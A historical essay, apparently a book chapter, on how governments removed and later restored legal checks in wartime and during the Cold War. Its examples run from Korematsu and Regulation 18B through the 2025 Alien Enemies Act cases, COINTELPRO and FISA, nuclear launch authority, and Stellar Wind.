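The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone of liberty without due process of law, which ordinarily means a charge and a hearing. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, General John DeWitt, the army's commander on the West Coast, warned that residents of Japanese descent might carry out sabotage or signal to enemy submarines. On 19 February 1942 Franklin Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066, which let military commanders exclude "any or all persons" from areas the commanders chose.

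Executive Order 9066 weakened legal checks by delegating power to military commanders. It named no ethnic group, and Roosevelt decided no individual case. General John DeWitt used the order to remove about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, about two-thirds of them American citizens, and the government held most of them in inland camps. Congress made it a crime to disobey the military's orders.

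Fred Korematsu, a welder in California, was convicted solely for staying in his home area. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction 6–3 on 18 December 1944, deferring to the military's judgment that it could not quickly separate the loyal from the disloyal. Justice Robert Jackson warned in dissent that the ruling's principle would remain available "like a loaded weapon" to any official with a plausible claim of urgent need.

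On the same day, the Court unanimously ruled for Mitsuye Endo, a California state employee whose loyalty the government did not dispute. It held that the executive order gave no authority to detain a loyal citizen, and so avoided the constitutional question. Officials had earlier offered to let Endo leave the camp if she stayed away from the West Coast, but she refused and remained in custody so that her case could continue. The day before the ruling, the army had announced that the mass exclusion would end in January 1945. The last camp closed in March 1946.

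The justices had decided both of the main cases on a misleading record. Kenneth Ringle, a naval intelligence officer, had reported in early 1942 that perhaps 3,500 people of Japanese descent nationwide might be dangerous, that naval intelligence had already identified the most dangerous of them, and that the government should judge the rest individually. In 1943 Edward Ennis, a Justice Department lawyer, warned the Solicitor General that withholding the report from the Court might amount to suppressing evidence, but the Solicitor General did not disclose it. The FBI and the Federal Communications Commission had also found no support for DeWitt's claims about signals to submarines. A footnote would have alerted the Court to this, but the War Department persuaded the government's lawyers to weaken it.

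In the first version of his report, DeWitt wrote that lack of time was not the problem, because he believed that no inquiry could tell loyal from disloyal Japanese Americans. That contradicted the government's argument in court that there was too little time for such an inquiry. The War Department changed the passage and burned copies of the original, but one survived. Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga, a researcher whom the government had held in the camps when she was a teenager, found it in the archives in the early 1980s.

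In 1983, Korematsu used these documents to persuade a federal judge to vacate his conviction. Gordon Hirabayashi, who had defied a curfew and the removal order, won a similar ruling on appeal in 1987. Congress apologized in the Civil Liberties Act of 1988 and gave $20,000 to each survivor. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that *Korematsu* was "gravely wrong the day it was decided", in an opinion that upheld a ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, writing that the majority was repeating the earlier Court's deference to a claim of national security.

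Hawaii provides some evidence that a milder policy might have been enough. People of Japanese descent made up more than a third of its population and lived much closer to the fighting than those on the mainland, yet the army interned only 1 or 2 percent of them, and no wave of sabotage followed. The comparison is imperfect because Hawaii was under martial law, and military courts tried civilians for ordinary crimes. The Supreme Court did not hold those trials unlawful until 1946, after the war had ended.

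### Britain's Regulation 18B

Britain began the war with the same check, habeas corpus, and removed it for some people by regulation. Regulation 18B of September 1939 let the Home Secretary detain anyone if he was "satisfied" that it was necessary. Members of Parliament objected, and the government changed the condition to "reasonable cause to believe" that the person had hostile origins or associations, among other grounds. When Germany overran Western Europe in the spring of 1940, the government feared an organized group of traitors and detained hundreds of British fascists. In all, it held about 1,800 people under the regulation.

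One of them was Robert Liversidge, a businessman, who sued the Home Secretary, John Anderson, for false imprisonment and asked the courts to make Anderson give his reasons. In *Liversidge v Anderson* (1941), the House of Lords refused by four votes to one. The majority held that Anderson needed only to believe in good faith that he had reasonable cause. That reading undid the change MPs had won two years earlier, though the wording stayed the same. Lord Atkin, dissenting, accused his colleagues of being "more executive minded than the executive".

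Detainees could still put their case to an advisory committee, and the Home Secretary had to tell Parliament how often he rejected its advice. The committee recommended many releases, and the number in custody fell steadily after 1940. The government revoked the regulation in May 1945. Judges took longer to repudiate the decision, but in 1979 Lord Diplock called the majority "expediently and, at that time, perhaps, excusably, wrong".

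Regulation 18B was milder than the American removals, partly because British officials considered people one at a time. Judges had little to do with the difference, since they deferred to the government in both countries.

### A sample of famous abuses

In these cases the restriction itself ended much sooner than the legal doctrine that had permitted it.

| Restriction | In force | Court decision allowing it | Later repudiation |
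|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of habeas corpus in the North | April 1861 – December 1865 | none from the Supreme Court | 1866, for military trials of civilians |
| Sedition Act | May 1918 – winter 1920–21 | 1919 | 1969 |
| Exclusion of Japanese Americans | February 1942 – January 1945 | 1944 | 2018 |
| Regulation 18B | September 1939 – May 1945 | 1941 | 1979 |

The four restrictions lasted about four years on average. In the model of removal and restoration, that would put *b*, the yearly chance that a removed check returns, at about 0.25. This is near the hopeful end of the model's table, but it is not a reliable estimate, because all four restrictions come from wars that had a definite end and that the government won.

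The sample is also biased towards abuses, because cases often become famous through lawsuits, apologies and shocking documents. Cases where a government kept legal checks in place get less attention. During the War of 1812, British troops burned Washington and many New England politicians openly opposed the war, yet James Madison sought no new sedition law. Few people remember that Congress refused to give Wilson the press censorship powers he wanted. A list of famous cases will therefore make governments look more likely to remove checks in a crisis than they are. Secrecy creates the opposite bias, because histories can't include cases where a government bypassed a check and no one found out.

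A case history also cannot establish what would have happened with the check in place. The arrests in Maryland may have saved Washington, or the bridge-burning may already have been over. But a case can refute a general claim. The Sedition Act's repeal shows that wartime powers can lapse, and *Korematsu* shows that the executive cannot be trusted to share its better information with the courts.

### The Alien Enemies Act

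In 1798, during an undeclared naval war with France, Congress passed several laws against foreigners and critics of the government. Sunset clauses ended the Sedition Act in 1801 and, after two years, the president's power to deport any foreigner he thought dangerous. The Alien Enemies Act had no sunset clause. According to the statute's notes in the legal database CounselStack, the act dates from 6 July 1798, and Congress extended it to women in 1918.

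The Alien Enemies Act lets the president detain and remove citizens of a hostile country without proof that they have done anything wrong. It applies when Congress has declared war, or when a "foreign nation or government" carries out, attempts or threatens an "invasion or predatory incursion" and the president proclaims it. Before 2025, presidents had invoked it three times, all in declared wars, according to MS NOW's *Supreme Court splits 5-4 to grant Trump emergency relief*. In *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948), the Supreme Court let the government use it against a German three years after Germany surrendered.

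The check at stake in 2025 was the ordinary deportation process, which requires the government to present a case against the individual. In *Invocation of the Alien Enemies Act* (Federal Register, 2025), dated 14 March, Donald Trump declared that Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, was invading the United States "at the direction, clandestine or otherwise, of the Maduro regime". He made every Venezuelan citizen aged 14 or over who belonged to the gang liable to immediate removal, except naturalized Americans and lawful permanent residents. The act does not cover an invasion by a gang acting alone, so the alleged role of a rival government was a legal condition for using it. Officials did not need to argue that Venezuela lacked any particular check.

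The administration reinterpreted the Alien Enemies Act to treat migration and drug trafficking as an invasion. The law professor Steve Vladeck writes in *The End of the Alien Enemies Act Litigation?* that the administration's intelligence agencies rejected the factual basis of the proclamation. This disagreement became public within months, while a similar one in *Korematsu* stayed hidden for about forty years.

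On 15 March 2025 James Boasberg, a federal judge in Washington, barred removals under the proclamation and told the government to turn its aircraft around. Two planeloads of migrants whom his order protected still went to El Salvador, where they spent months in prison. According to the Associated Press's *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (2026), the Justice Department maintains that it did not violate the order "as it was best construed". Unlike Taney's general, who openly refused to obey, the government claims to have complied, so the judge first has to establish what happened.

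On 7 April, the Supreme Court lifted Boasberg's orders by five votes to four, because the detainees had to seek habeas corpus in Texas, where the government was holding them. But all nine justices agreed that detainees were entitled to judicial review, and the majority required the government to give them notice early enough to seek it. When another group in Texas appeared to face removal within hours, the Court stopped the flights shortly before 1 a.m. on 19 April. It extended that protection on 16 May in *A. A. R. P. v. Trump* (Supreme Court, 2025) and found that about 24 hours' notice, with no explanation of how to object, was not enough.

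The courts have not settled whether the proclamation was lawful. Kudrin and Thomas (2025), in *Fifth Circuit Grants Preliminary Injunction Against AEA Tren de Aragua Removals*, report that a three-judge panel found that the facts the government had offered probably did not amount to an invasion or predatory incursion. The full appeals court agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled that decision. On 13 August 2026, it dismissed the appeal without ruling on the question. Chief Judge Elrod explained in *W.M.M. v. Trump* (2026) that the government had meanwhile deported all three petitioners under ordinary immigration law, and that no court had certified a class of other detainees who could continue the case. Endo had kept her case going by refusing to leave her camp, but a person facing deportation cannot choose to stay.

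Judge James Ho agreed with Elrod that the case was moot, but he would also have upheld the proclamation. He argued that judges do not question a declaration of war by Congress, so they should not question a president's finding of an invasion, which may rest on secret evidence. The act does mention both triggers together. But Congress gives power to someone else when it declares war, whereas a president who proclaims an invasion gives it to himself, which Rossiter's conditions for safe emergency rule do not allow.

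In practice, the check has mostly returned. Vladeck finds no public sign that the government has removed anyone under the act since 15 March 2025, and he thinks it decided to deport the petitioners by other means to avoid a defeat. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union told El Diario NY, in *¿Qué significa que Corte deseche demanda contra Ley de Enemigos Extranjeros* (2026), that the Supreme Court's bar on removals from northern Texas still stood and that people remained at risk. That order lasts until the appeals court has ruled and the justices have disposed of any timely petition for review, and the usual deadline for such a petition is in November 2026. Other suits are pending, but without a binding decision against Trump's reading of the act, a later president could rely on it again.

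Two disputes about the March 2025 flights are also unresolved. *DC Circ. Judges Clash Over Fate Of Deported Venezuelans* (Dreid, 2026) reports on a 25 September hearing over an order that the government help bring deported Venezuelans back. Four days later, the full appeals court in Washington heard argument on whether Boasberg may continue his contempt inquiry, which a panel had told him in April to end. Several judges seemed sceptical of the government's position, according to the Associated Press, but they did not say when they would rule.

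## Surveillance, secrecy and nuclear launch authority in the Cold War

Wartime restrictions on speech and liberty mostly ended within a few years because the wars ended, but the Cold War lasted more than forty years. Early in that period, a panel of presidential advisers argued in secret that the United States should give up some of its restraints because the Soviet Union had none.

### The Doolittle report

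In July 1954 President Dwight Eisenhower asked General James Doolittle, who had led the first bombing raid on Japan, to review the CIA's covert operations with three colleagues. Their *Report on the Covert Activities of the Central Intelligence Agency*, dated 30 September 1954 and since released by the CIA, used the Soviet threat to argue for fewer limits on covert action. The panel described the Soviet Union as "an implacable enemy whose avowed objective is world domination" and wrote that "there are no rules in such a game". Americans would therefore have to reconsider their ideas of "fair play". The panel wanted a covert organization that was, if necessary, "more ruthless" than the enemy's, and said nobody should be allowed to stand in its way.

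The panel gave little evidence that fair play had harmed the United States. Its most detailed complaint was that agents sent across Soviet borders had brought back negligible information, with a prohibitive loss of life. But fences, patrols and constant identity checks had stopped those agents, and more ruthless Americans would have met the same obstacles. The panel saw more promise in technology, including high-altitude photography, which did not reduce Americans' rights.

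The Doolittle Report found the CIA's legal powers adequate and did not ask Congress to repeal any law. It also set no date for a return to the old standards. The report was top secret, so nobody outside the government could dispute it. Some of the largest surveillance programmes against Americans were already running, so the report cannot have caused everything that followed.

### The missile gap

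The Soviet Union was a police state with hydrogen bombs, so the threat was real, but Americans badly misjudged the size of the threat. In August 1957 the Soviet government announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Politicians and journalists began to warn of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour.

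American intelligence agencies kept lowering their estimates of the Soviet force. The figures below come from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), except the June 1961 figure, which comes from a memo the U.S. State Department has published.

| Date of estimate | Date it referred to | Soviet ICBMs or launchers |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | mid-1960 to mid-1961 | 500 possible |
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 |
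| June 1961 | mid-1961 | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 |

Even the last figure was too high. A later estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), found that the Soviet Union had deployed its first ICBM on only four launchers, all at one complex. Day's *Of myths and missiles* also gives four. Excluding the pads at the Soviet test range, the February 1960 estimate was too high by a factor of at least 35. The United States was ahead by 1961 and probably as early as 1959, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

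Soviet secrecy explains much of the error. Before satellites, American analysts could watch missile tests but could not search most of the Soviet Union for launch sites, and they decided that the lack of evidence for deployment did not show that there were no missiles. In April 1960 a small interagency group reported that the test range was the only operational site, according to a recollection released by the U.S. Defense Department, but the official estimate hardly changed.

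Several parties also gained from high estimates of Soviet missiles. The Air Force, which stood to receive money for missiles and bombers, consistently gave higher figures than the Army and Navy. In September 1961 its intelligence chief still put the number of Soviet launchers that summer at about 50. John F. Kennedy used the missile gap in his 1960 presidential campaign. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* adds that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He later told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power.

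A rival's boasts are therefore poor evidence of how serious a threat is, even though they look like admissions. The missile gap mainly led to a larger American missile programme and did not itself remove a legal check. Still, the Soviet threat was real. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (September 1961) estimated that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Western Europe. Although launchers are large and stay in one place, counting them took four years, a new kind of satellite and a spy in the Soviet defence ministry. Outsiders would find it harder still to learn which orders and approvals limit a rival's officers.

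### Secret programmes against Americans

American law already restricted much of what the intelligence agencies did at home, but the agencies mostly bypassed these checks. Opening first-class mail without a warrant was a crime, and the Communications Act of 1934 barred telegraph companies from handing over customers' messages without legal process.

In Project SHAMROCK, three telegraph companies secretly gave the National Security Agency (NSA) and its predecessors millions of private telegrams between 1947 and 1975, without a judge's approval. The companies worried that they were breaking the law, and in 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal assured their executives that the administration would not prosecute them.

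Project MINARET grew out of requests in 1967 to find out whether foreign governments were behind riots and protests against the Vietnam War. The NSA searched international messages for names on a watch list, which came to include more than a thousand Americans, among them Martin Luther King and Senator Frank Church. The CIA ran Operation CHAOS to look for the same foreign influence and indexed about 300,000 names. The agency told Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon that it had found no foreign control of the anti-war movement, but the operation continued until 1973.

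Under COINTELPRO, which ran from 1956 to 1971, the FBI tried to disrupt political groups as well as watch them. The first target was the American Communist Party, which received money from Moscow. The FBI then extended the methods to the Socialist Workers Party, white supremacist groups, black nationalist groups and the student left. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages and tried to provoke rivalries that might end in killings. William Sullivan, who had run the FBI's intelligence division, testified that the bureau had used such techniques against Soviet agents, who had used them too. He said the bureau "did not differentiate" when it then turned them on domestic groups.

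Much of what the public knows about these programmes comes from *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the report of the Senate's Church Committee. The CIA opened nearly a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973, including one to Nixon when he was a candidate for president. The FBI opened at least 130,000 more between 1940 and 1966, and at one point it listed 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency. It investigated the NAACP, a civil rights organization, for more than 25 years over possible Communist ties, although a report in the first year found that the group tended to steer clear of Communists. A former White House aide described how such inquiries spread from "the kid with a bomb to the kid with a picket sign", and then to the kid with the other candidate's bumper sticker.

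SHAMROCK, MINARET, CHAOS, COINTELPRO and the two mail-opening programmes lasted about 17 years on average, compared with about four for the four famous wartime restrictions. In the model of removal and restoration, 17 years corresponds to a yearly chance of restoration (*b*) of about 0.06, close to the model's pessimistic value. Six programmes are a small sample, and most of them ended in the same few years. But secret removals should last longer, because their victims are less able to challenge them. As the Church Committee pointed out, the victims of earlier abuses knew what the government was doing to them and could go to court, whereas the sender of an opened letter usually did not know it had been opened.

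### The Church Committee and FISA

The secrecy broke down in stages. In 1971 burglars stole files from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and gave them to newspapers. The FBI closed COINTELPRO within weeks. The Watergate inquiry of 1973 revealed that the White House had used intelligence agencies at home. In December 1974 the reporter Seymour Hersh wrote that the CIA had spied on the anti-war movement, and a month later the Senate voted 82 to 4 to create a committee to investigate. The committee, chaired by Frank Church, interviewed some 800 witnesses and reviewed 110,000 documents, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*.

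The committee blamed all three branches of government. Presidents had not set limits, Congress had seldom asked what its money paid for, and judges had been reluctant to take up the few cases that reached them. The senators also answered Doolittle's panel almost in its own words, rejecting the view that American principles of "justice and fair play" had no place in the struggle against the enemies of freedom. John Tower, the Republican vice-chairman, acknowledged excesses but warned Congress not to restrain the president unnecessarily.

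Some of the committee's 96 recommendations led to lasting institutions. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed a year later. Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines for the FBI. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) by 95 votes to 1 in the Senate and 246 to 128 in the House, according to Maranzani, a writer for History.com.

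The Keith decision had left open whether foreign intelligence wiretaps inside the United States needed court approval. FISA required the government to get that approval from a special court, which sat in secret and at first had seven federal judges. A judge had to find probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent, and an American's lawful speech alone could not justify that finding. In an emergency, the attorney general could start a tap without an order if he applied to the court within 24 hours. The president could also authorize taps without court orders for up to 15 days after a declaration of war.

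Calling this a restoration slightly overstates it, because Congress had never expressly permitted or forbidden national security wiretaps. Presidents since Franklin Roosevelt had approved them on their own authority. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978* (1984) describes FISA as the first legislative authorization for intelligence wiretaps. Congress therefore gave the executive a firmer legal basis for wiretaps and required a judge's approval in return.

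### How checks returned while the rival remained

The Soviet Union was stronger in 1978, when it had well over a thousand ICBMs, than in 1954. If its existence had been the reason legal checks were absent in 1954, they should still have been absent in 1978.

A calmer period in the Cold War probably helped. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed arms control agreements in 1972, and Americans who were less afraid of the Soviets could pay more attention to what their own government was doing. But this can't be the whole explanation, because FISA stayed in force for the rest of the Cold War, even after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979 and relations became much worse. Jimmy Carter's 1978 executive order on intelligence did not last as long. Ronald Reagan replaced it with a looser one in 1981, which he could do alone, whereas he would have needed Congress to repeal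 FISA.

More importantly, the new checks did little to hinder the contest with Moscow. Reading the mail of American feminists and monitoring the NAACP for a quarter of a century had not weakened the Soviet Union, so the government lost little by stopping. FISA was also designed to let surveillance of actual Soviet agents continue. It provided for secret proceedings, judges who would learn the subject, and emergency surveillance that could begin before court approval. These provisions answered most of the objections that the government had raised in the Keith case. Congressional overseers later concluded that complying with the act had not harmed intelligence work. The FISA court almost never refused an application in its first two decades, which suggests that the act placed little burden on the government but leaves open how closely the judges examined the applications.

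The executive branch had its own reasons to accept judicial approval of surveillance, and both the Ford and Carter administrations supported legislation to require it. After Watergate and the Supreme Court's Keith decision, an agent who planted an unapproved microphone might be sued, as might a telephone company that helped him. Members of Congress had also learned that the agencies kept files on politicians. These conditions were unusual, and the others would have mattered little if the agencies' abuses had not first been exposed. Congress amended FISA after 2001.

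### Presidential control and pre-delegation

Launching a nuclear weapon leaves far less time for approval than tapping a telephone. The American authorization requirement began with Harry Truman, who said in 1948 that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop an atomic bomb. At first, a civilian agency kept the bombs. By 1956 the rule was part of a national policy paper, *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*, which The President and the Bomb reproduces. Only the president could authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and he would also decide whether to give any authorization in advance.

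In the US system for launching nuclear weapons that developed during the Cold War, the president consults advisers if there is time, proves his identity with a code and gives an order, which a command centre sends to the crews in encrypted form. The crews check that the message is authentic, and at a missile site two officers must turn their keys together. These checks test whether the order came from the right person, but nobody has to approve the president's decision. The Republic of Agora (2025) cites a Pentagon handbook that still calls him "the sole authority" for using the weapons.

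A Soviet attack might have killed the president or cut off communication with him before he could decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Eisenhower therefore authorized military commanders in advance to use them in such an emergency, a practice called pre-delegation. He began in the mid-1950s with weapons for shooting down bombers over American territory, and signed a broader authorization on 22 May 1957, three months before the Soviet ICBM test. Officials then worked for more than two years on the detailed instructions, which he approved in late 1959, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

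Eisenhower authorized a few top commanders, including the heads of the Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe, to use nuclear weapons if the enemy attacked the United States or a major American force and there was no time or no way to reach higher authority (Burr, 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). This authority lasted only until they could communicate with the president or whoever was acting in his place. Eisenhower tightened the wording several times so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation".

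The limits were looser in practice than on paper. The instructions did not clearly separate nuclear attacks from conventional ones, so the commander in Europe could have answered a Soviet tank offensive with nuclear weapons. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific as a RAND Corporation analyst, later wrote that communications between Hawaii and Washington failed for part of almost every day. Lost contact was part of the condition for acting without the president, so that part could be met in peacetime. Ellsberg also learned that the Pacific commander had passed similar authority to his subordinates, which meant that officers of lower rank than the president had intended could approve the use of nuclear weapons.

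Secrecy also kept allied governments from objecting, which would have been another check. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned in 1958 that if the instructions leaked, allies might try to restrict the weapons or expel American forces. Eisenhower responded by letting only six or seven commanders read them, each of whom would certify that he had shown them to nobody else. The public did not learn of the instructions until the 1980s. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reported in 1998 that they apparently continued under Kennedy and Johnson, and its sources claimed that some elements still existed.

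Eisenhower's reason was the speed of a Soviet attack, and it would have been just as strong however many approvals Soviet generals needed to launch one. Moscow did have authorization requirements. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet defence minister ordered his commander in Cuba not to use nuclear weapons without Moscow's approval.

### Locks on the weapons

Until the 1960s, presidential control of nuclear weapons depended mostly on soldiers obeying the rule. Members of Congress who toured NATO bases in Europe in 1960 found allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear weapons, guarded in some places by a single American sentry. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American nuclear weapons in Europe. These are coded locks inside the weapons that prevent arming until someone enters the right numbers. Later versions used longer codes and disabled the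 weapon after too many wrong guesses.

Many officers resisted the locks because a lock might fail, or the code might not arrive after the first attack had destroyed headquarters and radio stations. A weapon had to work whenever the president ordered it and never otherwise, and engineers called these two demands "always" and "never". Soldiers facing a surprise attack tended to worry about "always", and civilians about "never". The Navy kept such locks off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War, arguing that a submerged crew might be unable to receive a code.

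The best-known dispute concerns Minuteman, an ICBM that the Air Force began to deploy in 1962. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, wrote in 2004 that the Strategic Air Command had set the launch-enabling code to eight zeros and kept that code until 1977. According to Blair, crews had to confirm, as part of the launch checklist, that the panel showed only zeros. Robert McNamara, who had pressed for the locks as Defense Secretary, told Blair he was shocked. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that no Minuteman had ever used a code of eight zeros. Blair had first-hand knowledge, but the Air Force holds the records and would be embarrassed if he were right, so outsiders can't settle the dispute without the documents.

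If Blair was right, the lock was installed and worked as designed but provided no check. Two officers would still have had to turn their keys, and another launch crew would have had to agree, so one person could not have fired a missile alone. But several officers acting together would not have needed a code from anyone above them. The president and McNamara would have kept believing that the lock was a check, although the people it was meant to restrain had disabled it. Only someone outside the Strategic Air Command with the right to inspect the settings could have told them.

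Even a working lock on a nuclear weapon checks only for a code, which stands in for the president's approval. If commanders hold the codes in advance in case the president is killed, the lock can stop a thief or a rogue sergeant but not the commanders. A stronger lock does not solve this problem, but the government can make it less dangerous to wait for the president's order. Submarines that an enemy cannot find and missiles in hardened silos can survive a first strike, so the country can still retaliate if the order comes late. These forces made it easier to keep requiring presidential approval in the 1960s than in the 1950s, when the bombers stood on open runways.

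The history of the locks also shows that rivalry does not always remove checks. Kennedy added them four months before the Cuban missile crisis, and his successors extended them while the Soviet arsenal grew. Presidents had an obvious interest in locks that restrained their subordinates but showed no comparable interest in one that would have restrained the president.

### Steel mills and segregated schools

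The Supreme Court limited presidential power during the Korean War, the closest the United States came to open war with the Soviet bloc. In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills, arguing that the army could not do without their output. The mill owners sued, and on 2 June the Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman could not take the mills without authority from Congress. He returned them at once. The workers struck for 53 days, and officials complained of lost weapons production, but the war went on much as before.

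Congress had already given Truman a less drastic option, a 1947 law that let him ask a court to delay the strike for 80 days. When it passed that law, Congress considered and rejected a power to seize factories. Justice Robert Jackson, who had dissented in *Korematsu*, wrote in a concurring opinion that presidential power is at its "lowest ebb" when the president defies Congress's will. He discussed how the Weimar Republic's emergency powers had helped Hitler, and he suspected that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

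*Youngstown* shows that judges can enforce a check even when the wartime rival observes no such limit, but it doesn't show that they usually will. The seizure was public, the owners were rich, Truman was deeply unpopular and Congress had not backed him. A year earlier, most of the same justices had upheld prison sentences for leaders of the American Communist Party. Congress had made them easy to prosecute, and few voters wanted to defend them.

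Rivalry can also strengthen legal limits on government. In *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000), the legal historian Mary Dudziak argues that competition with Moscow helped end legally enforced racial segregation. Soviet newspapers and broadcasters publicized lynchings and segregated schools, and American diplomats reported that these stories hurt the United States in Asia and Africa, where both sides were looking for allies. In 1952 the Justice Department told the Supreme Court in *Brown v. Board of Education* that racial discrimination supplied "grist for the Communist propaganda mills". When the Court ruled against segregated public schools in May 1954, four months before Doolittle's panel reported, the government's foreign radio service began broadcasting the news within an hour.

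Dudziak finds that the Cold War also narrowed the civil rights movement, and she does not claim that it caused the movement. The government took away the passports of black critics such as the singer Paul Robeson, who described American racism to audiences abroad. Officials cared most about the country's image, so they had less reason to act on poverty or housing, which foreign newspapers covered less. The FBI cited a suspected Communist adviser as its reason for tapping Martin Luther King's telephone. The Cold War rivalry favoured legal limits when foreigners could see the abuse and the government wanted their good opinion, but it did much less for people whose mistreatment stayed secret.

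## Surveillance law after September 2001

FISA's requirement that a court approve foreign intelligence wiretaps survived the Cold War, but officials began to bypass it 23 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Judges have since regained part of their former role, and in late 2026 Congress was still debating how large their role should be.

### Stellar Wind

An FBI mistake before the attacks made FISA look like an obstacle to terrorism investigations. In August 2001 immigration officers arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, an al-Qaeda member who was taking flying lessons in Minnesota. The local FBI agents wanted to search his laptop, but their headquarters thought the evidence was too weak for a FISA order and never asked the court for one. A congressional inquiry later found that headquarters had misunderstood the legal standard.

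On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush signed a secret order that let the NSA conduct surveillance without orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Under the programme, codenamed Stellar Wind and later called the President's Surveillance Program, NSA employees chose people they linked to terrorism and collected their calls and emails if at least one party was outside the United States. The agency also collected metadata in bulk, which showed who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. Most of these records concerned people whom nobody suspected of anything.

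Bush renewed the order about every 45 days. Each time, intelligence officials wrote an assessment of the terrorist threat. These assessments became known as the "scary memos", according to a 2009 report by the inspectors general of five agencies. The government therefore regularly reviewed whether the threat was grave, but the executive branch, which wanted the programme, carried out the reviews itself.

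At first the White House told only one lawyer, John Yoo, about the programme in the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department unit whose opinions guide the rest of the executive. Yoo wrote that FISA did not restrict the president's national security surveillance unless Congress had clearly said so. His opinion did not address FISA's 15-day allowance after a declaration of war, which suggests that Congress had thought about wartime and set a limit. Few people could point this out. Vice President Dick Cheney's lawyer, David Addington, would not show the opinion to the NSA's own lawyers. Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of a few members of Congress who received briefings, complained to Cheney in a handwritten letter in 2003 that he could not evaluate the programme without consulting staff or lawyers.

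The New York Times revealed the wiretapping in December 2005. Bush replied that FISA suited long-term monitoring, but the government now had to move quickly to detect plots. Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA, said that the programme's trigger was "quicker and a bit softer" than FISA's, so the NSA wanted both to move faster and to listen on weaker evidence than a judge would have accepted.

The inspectors general found that most intelligence officials struggled to name specific cases where the programme had helped. An FBI study of a sample of the programme's leads from 2001 to 2004 found that 1.2 percent had made a significant contribution. Stopping one attack could justify pursuing many useless leads, but it would justify bypassing the court only if the NSA could not have got the useful lead with a court order.

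### The hospital visit of March 2004

Jack Goldsmith took over the Office of Legal Counsel in October 2003 and concluded that parts of the programme had no sound legal basis. In his memoir, *The Terror Presidency* (2007), he recalls Addington telling him that they were "one bomb away from getting rid of that obnoxious court". By early March 2004, Attorney General John Ashcroft and his deputy, James Comey, had agreed that the department could not certify the programme as lawful, and the current order was due to expire on 11 March.

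Ashcroft then fell seriously ill, and Comey took over his powers. On the evening of 10 March the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, and the chief of staff, Andrew Card, went to Ashcroft's hospital room to get his approval. Comey heard that they were coming and got there first. Ashcroft explained his objections and told the visitors that Comey was now the attorney general, and they left without a signature.

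Bush renewed the programme the next day anyway, with Gonzales signing in place of the attorney general. Comey, FBI Director Robert Mueller and several colleagues prepared to resign. On 12 March Bush spoke to Comey and Mueller and agreed to make changes. Later that month he stopped the bulk collection of email metadata.

Posner and Vermeule could fairly cite this as an example of the executive correcting itself without a judge, but Stellar Wind had already run for 29 months, and the correction depended on personnel changes and the threat of mass resignations in an election year. The public did not hear Comey's account until he testified in 2007.

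### From bypass to statute

The administration brought the programme under the FISA court's authority one part at a time. In July 2004 the court's presiding judge approved the bulk collection of email metadata, under a provision Congress had written for devices that record the numbers dialled from a single telephone. The court approved the bulk collection of telephone records in May 2006. In January 2007 a judge approved collecting the contents of calls and emails, but a few months later another judge would not renew the order on the same terms.

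Mike McConnell, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that the country was losing intelligence. He had a reasonable point about technology, because FISA's drafters had not foreseen that two foreigners might email each other through an American server. As a result, the government sometimes needed a court order to spy on people Congress had never meant to protect. McConnell said the paperwork for one telephone number took about 200 hours.

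In August 2007, just before its summer recess, Congress passed the Protect America Act, which let the government target people abroad without individual court orders. The act was set to expire after six months and lapsed in February 2008 after a short extension. That July, the FISA Amendments Act replaced it with a longer-lasting power, Section 702. The new act also blocked lawsuits against telephone companies for helping the NSA. This immunity was close to the ratification that Gross proposes, except that most members of Congress had not seen the classified record of the conduct they were excusing.

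For a call between a foreign target abroad and someone in the United States, the judge's part changed as follows.

| Law or programme | Who had the final say on the target | What a judge approved beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| FISA, 1978–2001 | a judge | each target, on probable cause |
| Stellar Wind, 2001–2007 | NSA employees | nothing until the January 2007 order |
| Protect America Act, 2007–2008 | NSA employees | nothing, but the court reviewed the targeting rules later |
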